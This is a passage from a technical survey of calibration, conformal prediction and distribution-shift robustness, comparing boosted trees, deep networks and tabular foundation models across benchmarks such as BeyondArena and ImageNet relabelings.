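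I would not take much reassurance from that fall. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a network that is underconfident at first can become better calibrated by accident. If accuracy drops from 90% to 76% and confidence from 80% to 74%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2 even though the network makes more than twice as many mistakes. Recalibration on ordinary data removes the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs to 1.6 points, but it raised EVA's by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and by 3.4 at severity 5. The underconfidence also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on skin images and corrupted those images, and calibration error then rose with the error rate for every design.

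In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners and new hospitals. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and averaging three networks improved calibration further. The best results came from averaging fine-tuned networks after applying temperature scaling to each one.

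For single networks, mixing some unrelated images into the calibration data improved calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. This probably works because the network can't be right about them, which raises the fitted temperature. Hekler and colleagues calibrated without such images, which may partly explain why recalibration sometimes did harm in their tests. However, the texture images often worsened calibration on ordinary data, and in ensembles they often worsened it under shift too.

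*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on two datasets of small photographs. *CALIBER* (2026) improves the calibration of two language models on unfamiliar question sets but describes calibration on OOD data as challenging.

### Ensembles of boosted trees, real and virtual

A boosted classifier already outputs probabilities, and some boosted regression models predict a variance along with the mean. Both measure data uncertainty only. To estimate knowledge uncertainty, Malinin and colleagues built ensembles of whole boosted models in three ways:

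- Stochastic gradient boosting fits each tree to a random part of the training data. Ten runs with different seeds give ten different models.
- Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting also adds Gaussian noise to the errors that each tree tries to correct, and shrinks the existing model slightly at each step. With enough steps, the models behave like draws from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data.
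- A virtual ensemble uses one model of the second kind. If it has 1,000 trees, the sum of the first 550 trees is one member, the first 600 another, and so on up to 1,000. These ten partial sums arise anyway while the computer adds up the trees, so the ensemble costs no more than a single model.

Members of a virtual ensemble share at least their first 550 trees, so they resemble each other closely. The Bayesian argument for virtual ensembles holds only in the limit of many trees, and *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) notes that the method lacks formal guarantees.

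Malinin and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could identify foreign records, which they took from an unrelated dataset and rescaled. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a foreign record has a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 50 is chance. All columns use Langevin boosting.

| Dataset | One model, total uncertainty | Ten models, knowledge uncertainty | Virtual ensemble, knowledge uncertainty |
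|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 50 | 89 | 85 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 67 | 92 | 90 |
| Customers who leave | 57 | 98 | 92 |
| Access requests (Amazon) | 87 | 74 | 67 |
| Concrete strength | 80 | 92 | 56 |
| Heating of buildings | 69 | 100 | 32 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 43 | 45 | 45 |

Real ensembles detected foreign records well on most datasets. Virtual ensembles did nearly as well on several classification tasks, which contain categorical features, but did poorly on the regression tasks. Records from an unrelated dataset are easier to detect than records of patients from a neighbouring hospital. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect OOD data in medical tables.

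Knowledge uncertainty predicted ordinary mistakes less well than total uncertainty on all 18 datasets. Ensembles were barely better than single models at ranking mistakes, probably because a boosted model already averages over many trees. A hospital that wants to catch wrong predictions for patients similar to those in the training data can therefore use the probabilities from a single model.

### Why trees can agree far from the training data

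Suppose ten boosted models were trained on glucose readings between 3 and 25 mmol/L, and their highest glucose thresholds lie between 11 and 13. A new laboratory reports glucose in mg/dL, so a healthy reading of 5 mmol/L becomes 90. Readings of 90 and 14 are both above every glucose threshold, so all ten models treat the healthy patient like a patient with severe diabetes. Their predictions agree about as closely as they do at 14, where training data were plentiful, and would agree just as closely at any higher reading.

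Malinin and colleagues saw this behaviour in artificial data, where predictions outside the training range matched those at its nearest edge. They also created two categorical features with nine values each and left some of the 81 combinations out of the training data. Nothing constrained the models' predictions for the missing combinations, so the models disagreed there, and knowledge uncertainty identified these combinations perfectly. Tree ensembles can thus detect a new combination of familiar values more easily than an extreme value.

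A ReLU network's outputs keep changing beyond the training range, so the outputs of an ensemble's members grow further apart there if their slopes differ. In regression, this spread helps flag unfamiliar inputs, but in classification every member can still approach 100% confidence in the same class.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any model, without assuming anything about the shape of its errors. The developer trains the model on one part of the data and computes a score $s_i$ for each of $n$ other cases, such as the absolute error $|y_i - f(x_i)|$. For a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, the method sorts the scores and takes

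$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest score}.$$

The interval for a new case is $f(x) \pm \hat q$. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 8 beats per minute and the model predicts a heart rate of 72, the interval runs from 64 to 80.

The guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate model, but the intervals will be wide.

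For classification, the method returns a set of classes. In adaptive prediction sets, the score is the total probability of all classes from the most likely down to the true one. The prediction set includes classes in order of decreasing probability, as long as their total probability is at most $\hat q$.

The argument fails under shift because the new error is no longer equally likely to take every rank. If errors follow a normal distribution and double in size, a 90% interval covers only 59% of cases. Coverage can also fall when the mix of patients changes, even if the error for each patient stays the same. Suppose there are five equally large age groups, and the intervals cover 95% of patients in four of them and 70% in the fifth, for an average of 90%. If the fifth group grows to 60% of patients, coverage falls to 80%.

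### Weighted conformal prediction and bounded shifts

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the patient mix. It gives each calibration case the importance weight $w(x_i)$, the ratio of new to old input density, and chooses

$$\hat q(x) = \min\left\{ q : \frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha \right\}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ of the new case appears only in the denominator. When the new case is very unlike the calibration cases, its weight is so large that no finite $q$ satisfies the condition. The interval is then infinite, which amounts to making no prediction. With 99 calibration cases whose weights add up to 99, this happens at $\alpha = 0.1$ when $w(x)$ exceeds 11.

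The method needs the correct weights and an unchanged $P(Y|X)$. If developers can't estimate the weights but can bound the size of the shift, they can still get a weaker guarantee. Lee (2026) explains in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* that the loss of coverage can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give the same event. If it is at most 0.05, a method designed for 90% coverage still covers at least 85% of cases, so a developer who needs 90% can aim for 95%.

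*C-GRPO* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for training language models under limited covariate shift. For a model trained and calibrated on school mathematics problems, measured coverage on other question sets stayed well above the bound. The limit on the shift is hard to choose because the scores depend on labels, so unlabelled records can't be used to confirm it.

Considering the worst subpopulation gives another bound. If the new patients are like some group that made up at least a share $a$ of the old ones, their miss rate can't exceed $\alpha/a$, because otherwise that group alone would have pushed the old miss rate above $\alpha$.

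| Method | What has to be true | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Old and new cases are exchangeable | $1-\alpha$ |
| Weighted conformal | $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed, the weights are correct, and the old data include every kind of new case | $1-\alpha$ |
| Limit on total variation | The score distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ | $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$ |
| Limit on subpopulation size | The new cases resemble at least a share $a$ of the old ones | $1-\alpha/a$ |

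All four guarantees are averages over patients, so coverage in a particular group can be lower.

### Measured coverage

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 95% intervals from 12 methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, boosted trees and conformal prediction, on seven datasets. On randomly held-out data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under hard shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. These shifts included an engine fault absent from the training data, an air sensor's first winter, and predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data.

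Neither trees nor networks were clearly better (Friedman test on the methods' ranks, p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, two methods' mean ranks would have to differ by about six to be significantly different, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The tree-based intervals stopped changing beyond the training range, while deep ensembles tended to rank their errors correctly but made their intervals too narrow. Tuning the methods on familiar data didn't help, and gains on the validation set had almost no correlation (0.04) with gains under the hard shifts.

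Weighted conformal prediction kept roughly the right coverage on the cases it answered, but under the hard shifts it gave no answer for 85% of cases. It gave no answer just as often with exact weights, because too few calibration cases resembled the new ones. On the concrete data, it covered only 67% of the few cases it answered. It also can't detect a change in $P(Y|X)$, such as the new engine fault, which produced sensor readings in the familiar range.

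Lee found even larger losses with LightGBM, using 90% prediction sets for eight supply-chain tasks. Lee trained the models on records up to January 2020, calibrated the prediction sets on data from February to July, and tested them on data from later in the pandemic. The table shows results for six of the tasks, averaged over 50 seeds. Its second column gives the most important feature's share of total importance, measured by SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features.

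| Prediction | Share of top feature | Coverage, February–July | Coverage, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales group | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Plant | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% |

Standard drift tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which would fail. The top feature's share was more informative. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83. A model that depends mostly on one feature has little else to use when that feature stops working. Still, the sales-office model was above Lee's 40% warning threshold and lost no coverage. The threshold also came from the same eight tasks, and the correlation was much weaker for networks (0.43). I would treat a high share as a reason to examine the model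 more closely, not as a prediction of failure.

Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the prediction sets after misses and shrinks them after hits, and so needs a continuing supply of labels. Coverage recovered by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks, but the sets for sales group became too large to be useful, containing 74% to 89% of all 459 classes.

### Stable, confident and wrong

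The glucose example shows why low entropy and low variance can mislead, although the draft ISO standard treats them as signs of robustness. The table gives possible results for one healthy patient in each laboratory's unit.

| | Recorded as 5 (mmol/L) | Recorded as 90 (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 95% |
| Range over ten models | 8–12% | 94–96% |
| Entropy of the average, nats | 0.33 | 0.20 |
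| Effect of 10% noise in the reading | Small changes | None |

The wrong prediction has lower entropy, varies less between models and is more stable under noise than the right one, so it looks more robust on all three measures. An ensemble of networks can fail in the same way if all its members rely on the same misleading feature, because that feature can make them agree even when they are wrong.

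This also happens with real data. On the supply-chain tasks that failed worst, entropy fell and prediction sets shrank after the shift, even though coverage dropped sharply. Monitoring only average entropy would therefore have indicated an improvement.

Mikriukov and colleagues found that when the trees in a random forest disagreed little (low variance), explanations of the forest's predictions changed less under noise. Setting aside the more uncertain half of the cases raised the share of stable explanations from about 81% to 99.6% on a dataset of beans, but only from about 64% to 74% on wines. An explanation counted as stable if its ranking of features stayed the same, so these figures don't measure whether the predictions were right. For LightGBM and CatBoost, the uncertainty came from a separate random forest, so it reflected the data more than the boosted model.

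### Flagging, abstaining and handing over

Miscalibrated confidence can still rank cases. In the example with two levels of confidence, suppose the hospital sends every patient below 90% confidence to a doctor. Before the shift, the model handles 60% of patients and is correct for 95% of them. After the shift, it handles 50% and is correct for 85% of them, well above its 67.5% accuracy on all patients. But the error rate among the patients it handles has tripled, and the hospital would only notice that referrals had risen from 40% to 50%.

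The ranking becomes much less useful when new cases belong to none of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten kinds of bacteria from DNA and added sequences from 60 other kinds to the test set. Even with the best method, a deep ensemble, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

Evaluators therefore need to test an abstention threshold on shifted data and report both the share of cases the model answers and its accuracy on those cases. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 98% of cases on the five datasets where the hard shift required extrapolation. Abstaining that often may be correct, but the operator then needs another way to handle almost every case.

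ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to an operator when it detects unusual conditions. The test then has to measure how well the system detects those conditions. A hospital should also work out how many patients doctors would have to take over at once, since a distribution shift can trigger many handovers at the same time.

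Such a test should include simple rules as well as uncertainty estimates. A check that glucose lies between 3 and 25 would have rejected the reading of 90 before it reached any of the ten models.

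## Are gradient-boosted trees more robust than deep networks?

Neither family is more robust to every disturbance. In the benchmarks run so far, boosted trees tend to do better when a sensor sticks or has a constant bias, and tuned networks tend to do better on data from later periods. For new groups, the results are too similar to show which does better. Part of this pattern follows from how each kind of model computes its predictions.

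### Noise near a split

A noisy reading changes a decision tree's output only if it lands on the other side of a split. For a reading $d$ standard deviations from the split and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{cross}) = \Phi(-d/\sigma).$$

If a reading is 0.5 from a threshold, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes it across with probability 16%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability is about three in ten million.

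But some readings are always close to the split. If the feature is normally distributed and the split is at its mean, the share of all readings that cross is $\arctan(\sigma)/\pi$. That share is 14.8% when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and still 3.2% when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

A boosted model has many splits on an important feature. Suppose 100 thresholds lie evenly between −2 and 2, and the prediction rises by a hundredth of its range at each one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a reading by 0.08 on average, which is two thresholds, so the prediction changes by about 2% of its range. A straight line with the same total rise would change by the same amount. With this many thresholds, the trees behave almost like a smooth function and lose most of their protection against small noise. They keep that protection on features with a few widely spaced splits.

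### Readings outside the training range

Far outside the training data, the trees' output is flat, while a ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line and can keep growing. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a two-layer network approaches this line quickly. The proof applies to a theoretical setting for very wide networks, but experiments showed the same behaviour at other depths and widths.

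Suppose gradient-boosted trees and a deep network both predict electricity demand from temperature. In the training data, demand rises by 2 megawatts (MW) per degree and reaches 70 MW at 35 °C, the highest temperature recorded. If the sensor then reports 45 °C, the trees predict about 70 MW, while a network that extends the linear trend predicts 90 MW.

| What happened | Actual demand | Error of the trees | Error of the network |
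|---|---|---|---|
| The heat is real | 90 MW | 20 MW | 0 MW |
| The sensor is faulty and the true temperature is 30 °C | 60 MW | 10 MW | 30 MW |

If the faulty sensor reported 145 °C, the trees would still be off by 10 MW, but the network would be off by 230 MW. The trees have the lower average error on readings of 45 °C if more than half of those readings are faulty.

A developer can give a network the same protection by clipping each input to its training range, but then the network, like the trees, can't follow a real trend beyond that range. Without clipping, the network may extrapolate with the wrong slope, because the theorem guarantees only a straight line. Neither model is protected against a sensor that sticks at a plausible value.

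Trees can follow a trend if they don't predict the final value directly. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), the trees output the parameters of a forecasting model, which then computes the forecast. If the trees output a growth factor of 1.1 and the last value was 150, the forecast is 165, even if no training value exceeded 150. Replacing constant leaves with linear ones made little difference to accuracy in this design.

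### Groups already in the training data

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, using more than 340,000 trained configurations. The models included random forests, three kinds of boosted trees, and networks trained with methods that focus on the groups or cases with the highest loss. The study divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, such as race and sex, and measured each model's accuracy in the group where it was least accurate.

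The trees matched or beat these networks, although the trees were not trained to protect any group. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than two of the main robust training methods, both overall and in the worst group. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy than every tree model on only two datasets, and neither difference was significant. On one of those datasets, the other method was a fairness procedure that itself used boosted trees.

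The method of choosing the final model also mattered. When Gardner and colleagues picked the configuration with the lowest loss on the share of cases it predicted worst, worst-group accuracy often fell a lot for the robust networks but only a little for XGBoost. Trees also took far less computation. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, or about 7 seconds each, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 GPU-days, or about 26 minutes each.

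The study doesn't show that tree structure causes this robustness. According to the study, the robustness probably follows from the trees' high accuracy in general, since overall and worst-group accuracy were strongly correlated (median 0.87). The study also could not separate the effect of the model from that of the training method, because the robust methods require a model that gradient descent can train. *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (Gardner, 2024) draws on this study and TableShift and similarly concludes that standard models with low in-distribution error were as robust as any. But the four groups were all in the training data, so the 2022 results are weak evidence of how the models would perform at a new hospital, and tabular networks have improved a lot since then.

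### BeyondArena

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much broader comparison. Its benchmark, BeyondArena, contains 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates. Each dataset is split according to how people would use the model, with 103 split at random, 21 by time and 18 by group.

The 11 models include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, two networks trained separately on each dataset (RealMLP and TabM), and three tabular foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). The other three are linear models and two kinds of tree ensemble without boosting. All 11 ran with their default settings. The eight that aren't foundation models also ran after tuning over 25 random configurations and as ensembles of tuned configurations.

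The main score is Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. A model rated $d$ points above another should beat it with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. XGBoost with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1139 | 1189 | 1208 |
| LightGBM | 991 | 1149 | 1188 |
| XGBoost | 1000 | 1112 | 1138 |
| RealMLP | 1056 | 1202 | 1283 |
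| TabM | 1111 | 1169 | 1212 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 | – | – |
| TabICLv2 | 1205 | – | – |

Whether CatBoost or RealMLP performs better depends on whether they are tuned and ensembled. With default settings, CatBoost should beat RealMLP in 62% of comparisons. After tuning and ensembling, RealMLP should win 61%. Tuning alone puts RealMLP only 13 points ahead, which is well within the confidence intervals, so RealMLP needs ensembling for a clear lead. Per 1,000 rows, RealMLP took about three times as long as CatBoost to tune, and its ensemble took 13 times as long to make predictions.

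These ratings cover all 142 datasets. The next table shows which of the 27 versions ranked best in each part of the benchmark. RealMLP here always means the tuned and ensembled version. The last column gives the share of the 351 pairs of versions that differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests.

| Datasets | Number | Best average rank | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
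| Split by time | 21 | RealMLP | 43.9% |
| Split by group | 18 | RealMLP | 5.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP | 55.8% |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP | 55.8% |

Boosted trees don't rank first for any type of split or any size, but CatBoost ranks first on the 30 datasets where a categorical feature has more than 50 categories.

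RealMLP's first place on grouped data is weak evidence. Only 18 of the 351 pairs of models differed significantly, so at least eight of the 26 other models were not significantly worse than RealMLP. Purucker and colleagues still treat the top rank as a robust recommendation, which seems too strong for a result from 18 datasets.

Results on grouped data also depend on how the data are prepared. For tasks where labels vary within a group, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group. Keeping the column reversed the order of six of the 21 pairs among seven models, so Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between rankings, was only 0.43.

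The effects of time and dataset size are hard to separate, because 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Purucker and colleagues used regression to predict the rank of the best foundation model (out of 28) from eight properties of each dataset. Having more than 100,000 rows worsened the rank by 8.0 places, a grouped split by 5.9, and a temporal split by only 0.2 (interval −2.8 to 3.1). Foundation models therefore seem to do badly on the temporal datasets mainly because those datasets are large. There is no such regression comparing boosted trees with RealMLP, so RealMLP's lead on later periods could also come from dataset size.

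BeyondArena measures performance after a shift but not how much the shift reduced performance, because its random and temporal splits use different datasets. RealMLP's results may simply reflect higher accuracy on large tables rather than greater robustness. The scoring may also put trees at a slight disadvantage, because the benchmark scores multiclass tasks by log loss without first recalibrating the probabilities. Recalibration improved the tree models significantly but made RealMLP worse.

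### The wrong validation split

A random validation split can mislead in the same way as a random test split. If the validation patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, tuning can favour settings that help the model recognize those hospitals.

Purucker and colleagues tested this on the grouped and temporal datasets by replacing the matching validation splits with random ones, while keeping the test sets the same. The matching splits gave better results in almost all cases. LightGBM and the linear models benefited significantly, while extremely randomized trees, an ensemble without boosting, hardly changed. A tuned ensemble of these randomized trees beat LightGBM with default settings under random validation but lost to it under matching validation. The experiment didn't include RealMLP or TabM, so it doesn't show whether the wrong validation split hurts networks more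 than boosted trees.

Using the wrong test split distorts model rankings more. On musk, a grouped drug-activity dataset, almost every model had zero error under a random test split. Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings under the correct and incorrect splits was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for a second dataset, so about a fifth and a quarter of model pairs, respectively, changed order.

### TabPFN-3.5 and the group identifier

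Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports that a new foundation model narrows these gaps. The model ranks first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned and ensembled networks remain ahead on grouped, temporal and large data. On datasets with at most 100,000 rows, it matches the best rivals on grouped and temporal data. Prior Labs notes that the temporal datasets, and to a lesser extent the grouped ones, also tend to be large, which confounds the comparison. About 12 of the 21 temporal datasets are large, so the temporal result for smaller datasets is based on about nine.

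The result for new groups depends on Prior Labs' decision to keep the group identifier as an input for its own models on tasks where labels vary within a group.

| Grouped datasets | TabPFN-3.5 without the identifier | TabPFN-3.5 with the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 1187 Elo, 9th | 1267 Elo, 4th |
| At most 100,000 rows | 1240 Elo, 6th | 1288 Elo, 1st |

A new hospital's identifier matches nothing in the training data, but the column probably helps the network group the training patients by hospital. Prior Labs reasonably argues that tuned models already get similar information from validation splits that keep groups apart. It also tried the identifier on the other models, and only the foundation model TabFM improved. However, it ran these trials only with default settings, so a tuned CatBoost or RealMLP might still benefit. It also seems to have chosen the identifier's encoding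 using results on the benchmark itself, which would make the scores somewhat too high.

Prior Labs, the maker of TabPFN, is involved in both studies. *Beyond IID* has several authors who work with Prior Labs, two of whom helped develop TabPFN. Another author helped develop both RealMLP and TabICLv2. No author declares having helped develop XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. The finding that TabPFN-2.6 falls behind on large and grouped data is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. The claim that TabPFN-3.5 has caught up needs independent testing.

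### Comparing the loss instead of the score

A model that starts with a higher score can stay ahead under a disturbance without being more robust to it. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, with ten seeds each. On clean data, TabPFN scored 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828. With columns of pure noise added, they scored 0.845 and 0.821, so TabPFN's lead shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.024.

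TabPFN had a higher average score than XGBoost under all eight disturbances the study tested, though one of the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. The study concludes that TabPFN dominates under all eight, but TabPFN's score fell more than XGBoost's under five of them and less under three. Its biggest advantage was under an attack called hub poisoning, where its score fell by 0.026 and XGBoost's by 0.046. Most of the other differences between the two models' drops were 0.012 or less, so the results give no clear reason to call either model more robust.

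TableShift's results for new groups are consistent with this, because ordinary networks and boosted trees fell close to a single line when OOD accuracy was plotted against ID accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) extended this to nine foundation models on three of the TableShift tasks. Models with better ID scores tended to have better OOD scores, and the average shift gap was no smaller for models pretrained on real tables than for those pretrained on synthetic ones.

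Loza and colleagues did not test boosted trees, and their gaps can't be compared with the earlier ones for trees because they measured the c-statistic, while the TableShift gaps were in accuracy. A change in label frequencies can lower accuracy sharply without affecting how well a model ranks cases. The estimates are also imprecise. On the home-equity credit task, the ID test set has only 278 borrowers, so the standard error of the ID score is at least about 0.03, while the largest gap in the study was 0.060.

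### Results by kind of disturbance

Wrong training labels could plausibly harm boosted trees more than other models, because each new tree tries to correct the earlier trees' errors, including apparent errors caused by wrong labels. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) replaced up to half of the training labels in six two-class datasets with random ones. If the classes are equally common, a random label is still right about half the time, so at most about a quarter of the labels were wrong. TabICLv2 tended to lose less performance than the tree-based models, but the test was small and TabICLv2's developers ran it.

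The table combines these results with those from earlier benchmarks.

| Disturbance | Result so far | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | No clear difference | Depends on how many splits lie near the readings |
| Stuck or biased sensor | XGBoost had a lower average error than ModernTCN in MuViS-C | One training seed per model, and only one faulty sensor at a time |
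| Missing features | XGBoost lost more accuracy than a plain network | 12 datasets, with gaps filled by a typical value |
| Wrong training labels | TabICLv2 tended to lose less than trees | Six datasets |
| Known groups in new proportions | Trees matched or beat networks trained for robustness | The networks date from 2022 or earlier |
| New groups | RealMLP ranks first, but few differences are significant | 18 datasets, and sensitive to the group identifier |
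| Later periods | RealMLP ranks first | Most of the datasets are also large |

Which family looks more robust can depend as much on what the comparison holds equal, such as tuning or starting accuracy, as on the type of disturbance. A team using default settings can expect better results from CatBoost than from RealMLP, but RealMLP is also worth trying if the team can tune and ensemble its models. In the existing evidence, neither family consistently loses less accuracy when both start at the same level.

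The evidence is weakest on how the two families compare when several sensors fail at once, which Brandt and colleagues did not test, and on how they compare on data from later periods when their training sets are the same size. To answer the second question, researchers could train both families on samples of 10,000, 100,000 and a million rows from the large temporal datasets, with the same tuning budget, and test every model on held-out rows from the training period and on later rows. This would show whether RealMLP is more robust to changes over time or just learns more from large tables.

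## Why can a reported robustness figure mislead?

A narrow confidence interval around a drop in accuracy means that another sample of the same kind would give a similar figure, not that the shift caused the drop. Wrong labels, how the test set was collected, earlier exposure to similar data, tuning and averaging can each change a robustness figure by several points, often more than the difference between the models being compared.

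### Wrong labels in tests made of hard cases

When models get nearly everything right on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the cases that models still get wrong. The harder test also includes mislabeled cases, because a correct answer counts as wrong when the label is wrong.

If a test set is built from a model's apparent errors, a more accurate model produces a test set with a larger share of wrong labels. Suppose 2% of 10,000 two-class records are mislabeled, and a model predicts the true class 95% of the time. It then appears to be wrong on 490 correctly labeled records and 190 mislabeled ones, so 28% of its apparent errors are label errors. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is 67%.

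*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabeled twice. Overall, 11.1% of the images have a wrong label, but the share is 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 tested classifiers, which were trained on ImageNet labels, get wrong. Another 26% of the 1,892 have a correct label but show several labeled objects. Only 11% are correctly labeled pictures of one object, which is what such a test is supposed to contain.

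If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that every model gets wrong, and $c$ the same share among mislabeled images, then the share of wrong labels in the new test is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Guo's figures imply that the test includes about 21% of the mislabeled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones. The numbers depend on who did the relabeling. Under the other relabeling, 15.7% of all images and 69% of the selected ones have wrong labels. The two relabelings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, but both show a much higher share of wrong labels among the selected images. The same is true of a separate test set, ImageNet-V2, where the share rises from 11.9% to 67%.

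Label errors can produce a shift gap even if the shift doesn't reduce the model's true accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the images in each of two test sets, but 11% of the labels are wrong in the first set and 32% in the second. If its predictions never match a wrong label, its measured accuracy is 80% on the first set and 61% on the second.

The 32% figure comes from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. About a third of the images that the benchmark took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo calculated the effective robustness of 22 image–text models like CLIP before and after adding corrected answers. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy is above or below what a line fitted to other models predicts.

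| Part of ImageNet-Hard | Original answers | With corrections | Source of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | −3.7 points | +2.1 points | People and two AI models |
| Images from ImageNet | −12.5 points | −8.4 points | People |
| Images from other sources | +6.5 points | +14.7 points | Two AI models |

After label corrections, image–text models go from less robust than expected to more robust than expected on the whole benchmark. This change of sign depends on corrections by AI models, which chose from answers that an image–text model had helped propose. With human corrections alone, effective robustness rises by 4 points but stays negative. The line used to predict expected accuracy is also still based on ImageNet accuracy measured with the original labels, some of which are wrong. It is therefore safer to conclude that label errors can shift effective robustness by several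 points than that image–text models are more robust than the others. Guo suggests that wrong labels may lower image–text models' accuracy the most because CLIP selected the images, but has not tested this.

Accuracy and rankings changed less. When Guo counted as correct only the classes that people had found in each ImageNet image, the best model's accuracy rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2), and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

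Test sets built from model failures do not always contain many wrong labels. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. One person labeled 200 of them without seeing any predictions and found wrong labels on 10% of the images they could decide (interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. This is probably because ImageNet-A's makers had people pick out clear pictures of single objects from the misclassified photographs, since a similar selection rule without that step gave 24% wrong labels. The 10% estimate is rough, because the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images and missed 4 of 14 known errors in a check. In AdVQA, a set of image questions that had fooled models, annotators disagreed about the official answers less often than in an ordinary question set (10.5% against 19.2%). Its makers had also removed invalid questions.

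The remedy is to check the selected cases by hand before calling them hard. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabelings confirmed as showing only the labeled class. Another 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on the selected images, 44% on the confirmed ones and 79% on the whole validation set. The confirmed images were still difficult, but their gap to the whole set was 35 points instead of 57. A hospital that builds a test from its current model's mistakes should also check those patient records by hand.

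### ImageNet-V2: how a careful copy became harder

The way researchers select test cases can lower measured accuracy even when the labels are right. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to make a second ImageNet test set as similar as possible to the first. They collected photographs from the same website and period as the originals and asked paid online workers which ones showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. For each class, the researchers chose ten images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those in the original set.

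Accuracy on the new set, ImageNet-V2, was about 11 to 14 points lower. Chance could not explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a 95% interval of at most ±1 point. Years of tuning on the original test set probably didn't cause it either, because that would have made newer models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old set came with 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They also made three test sets from the same pool, which showed how much the selection rule matters.

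| Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
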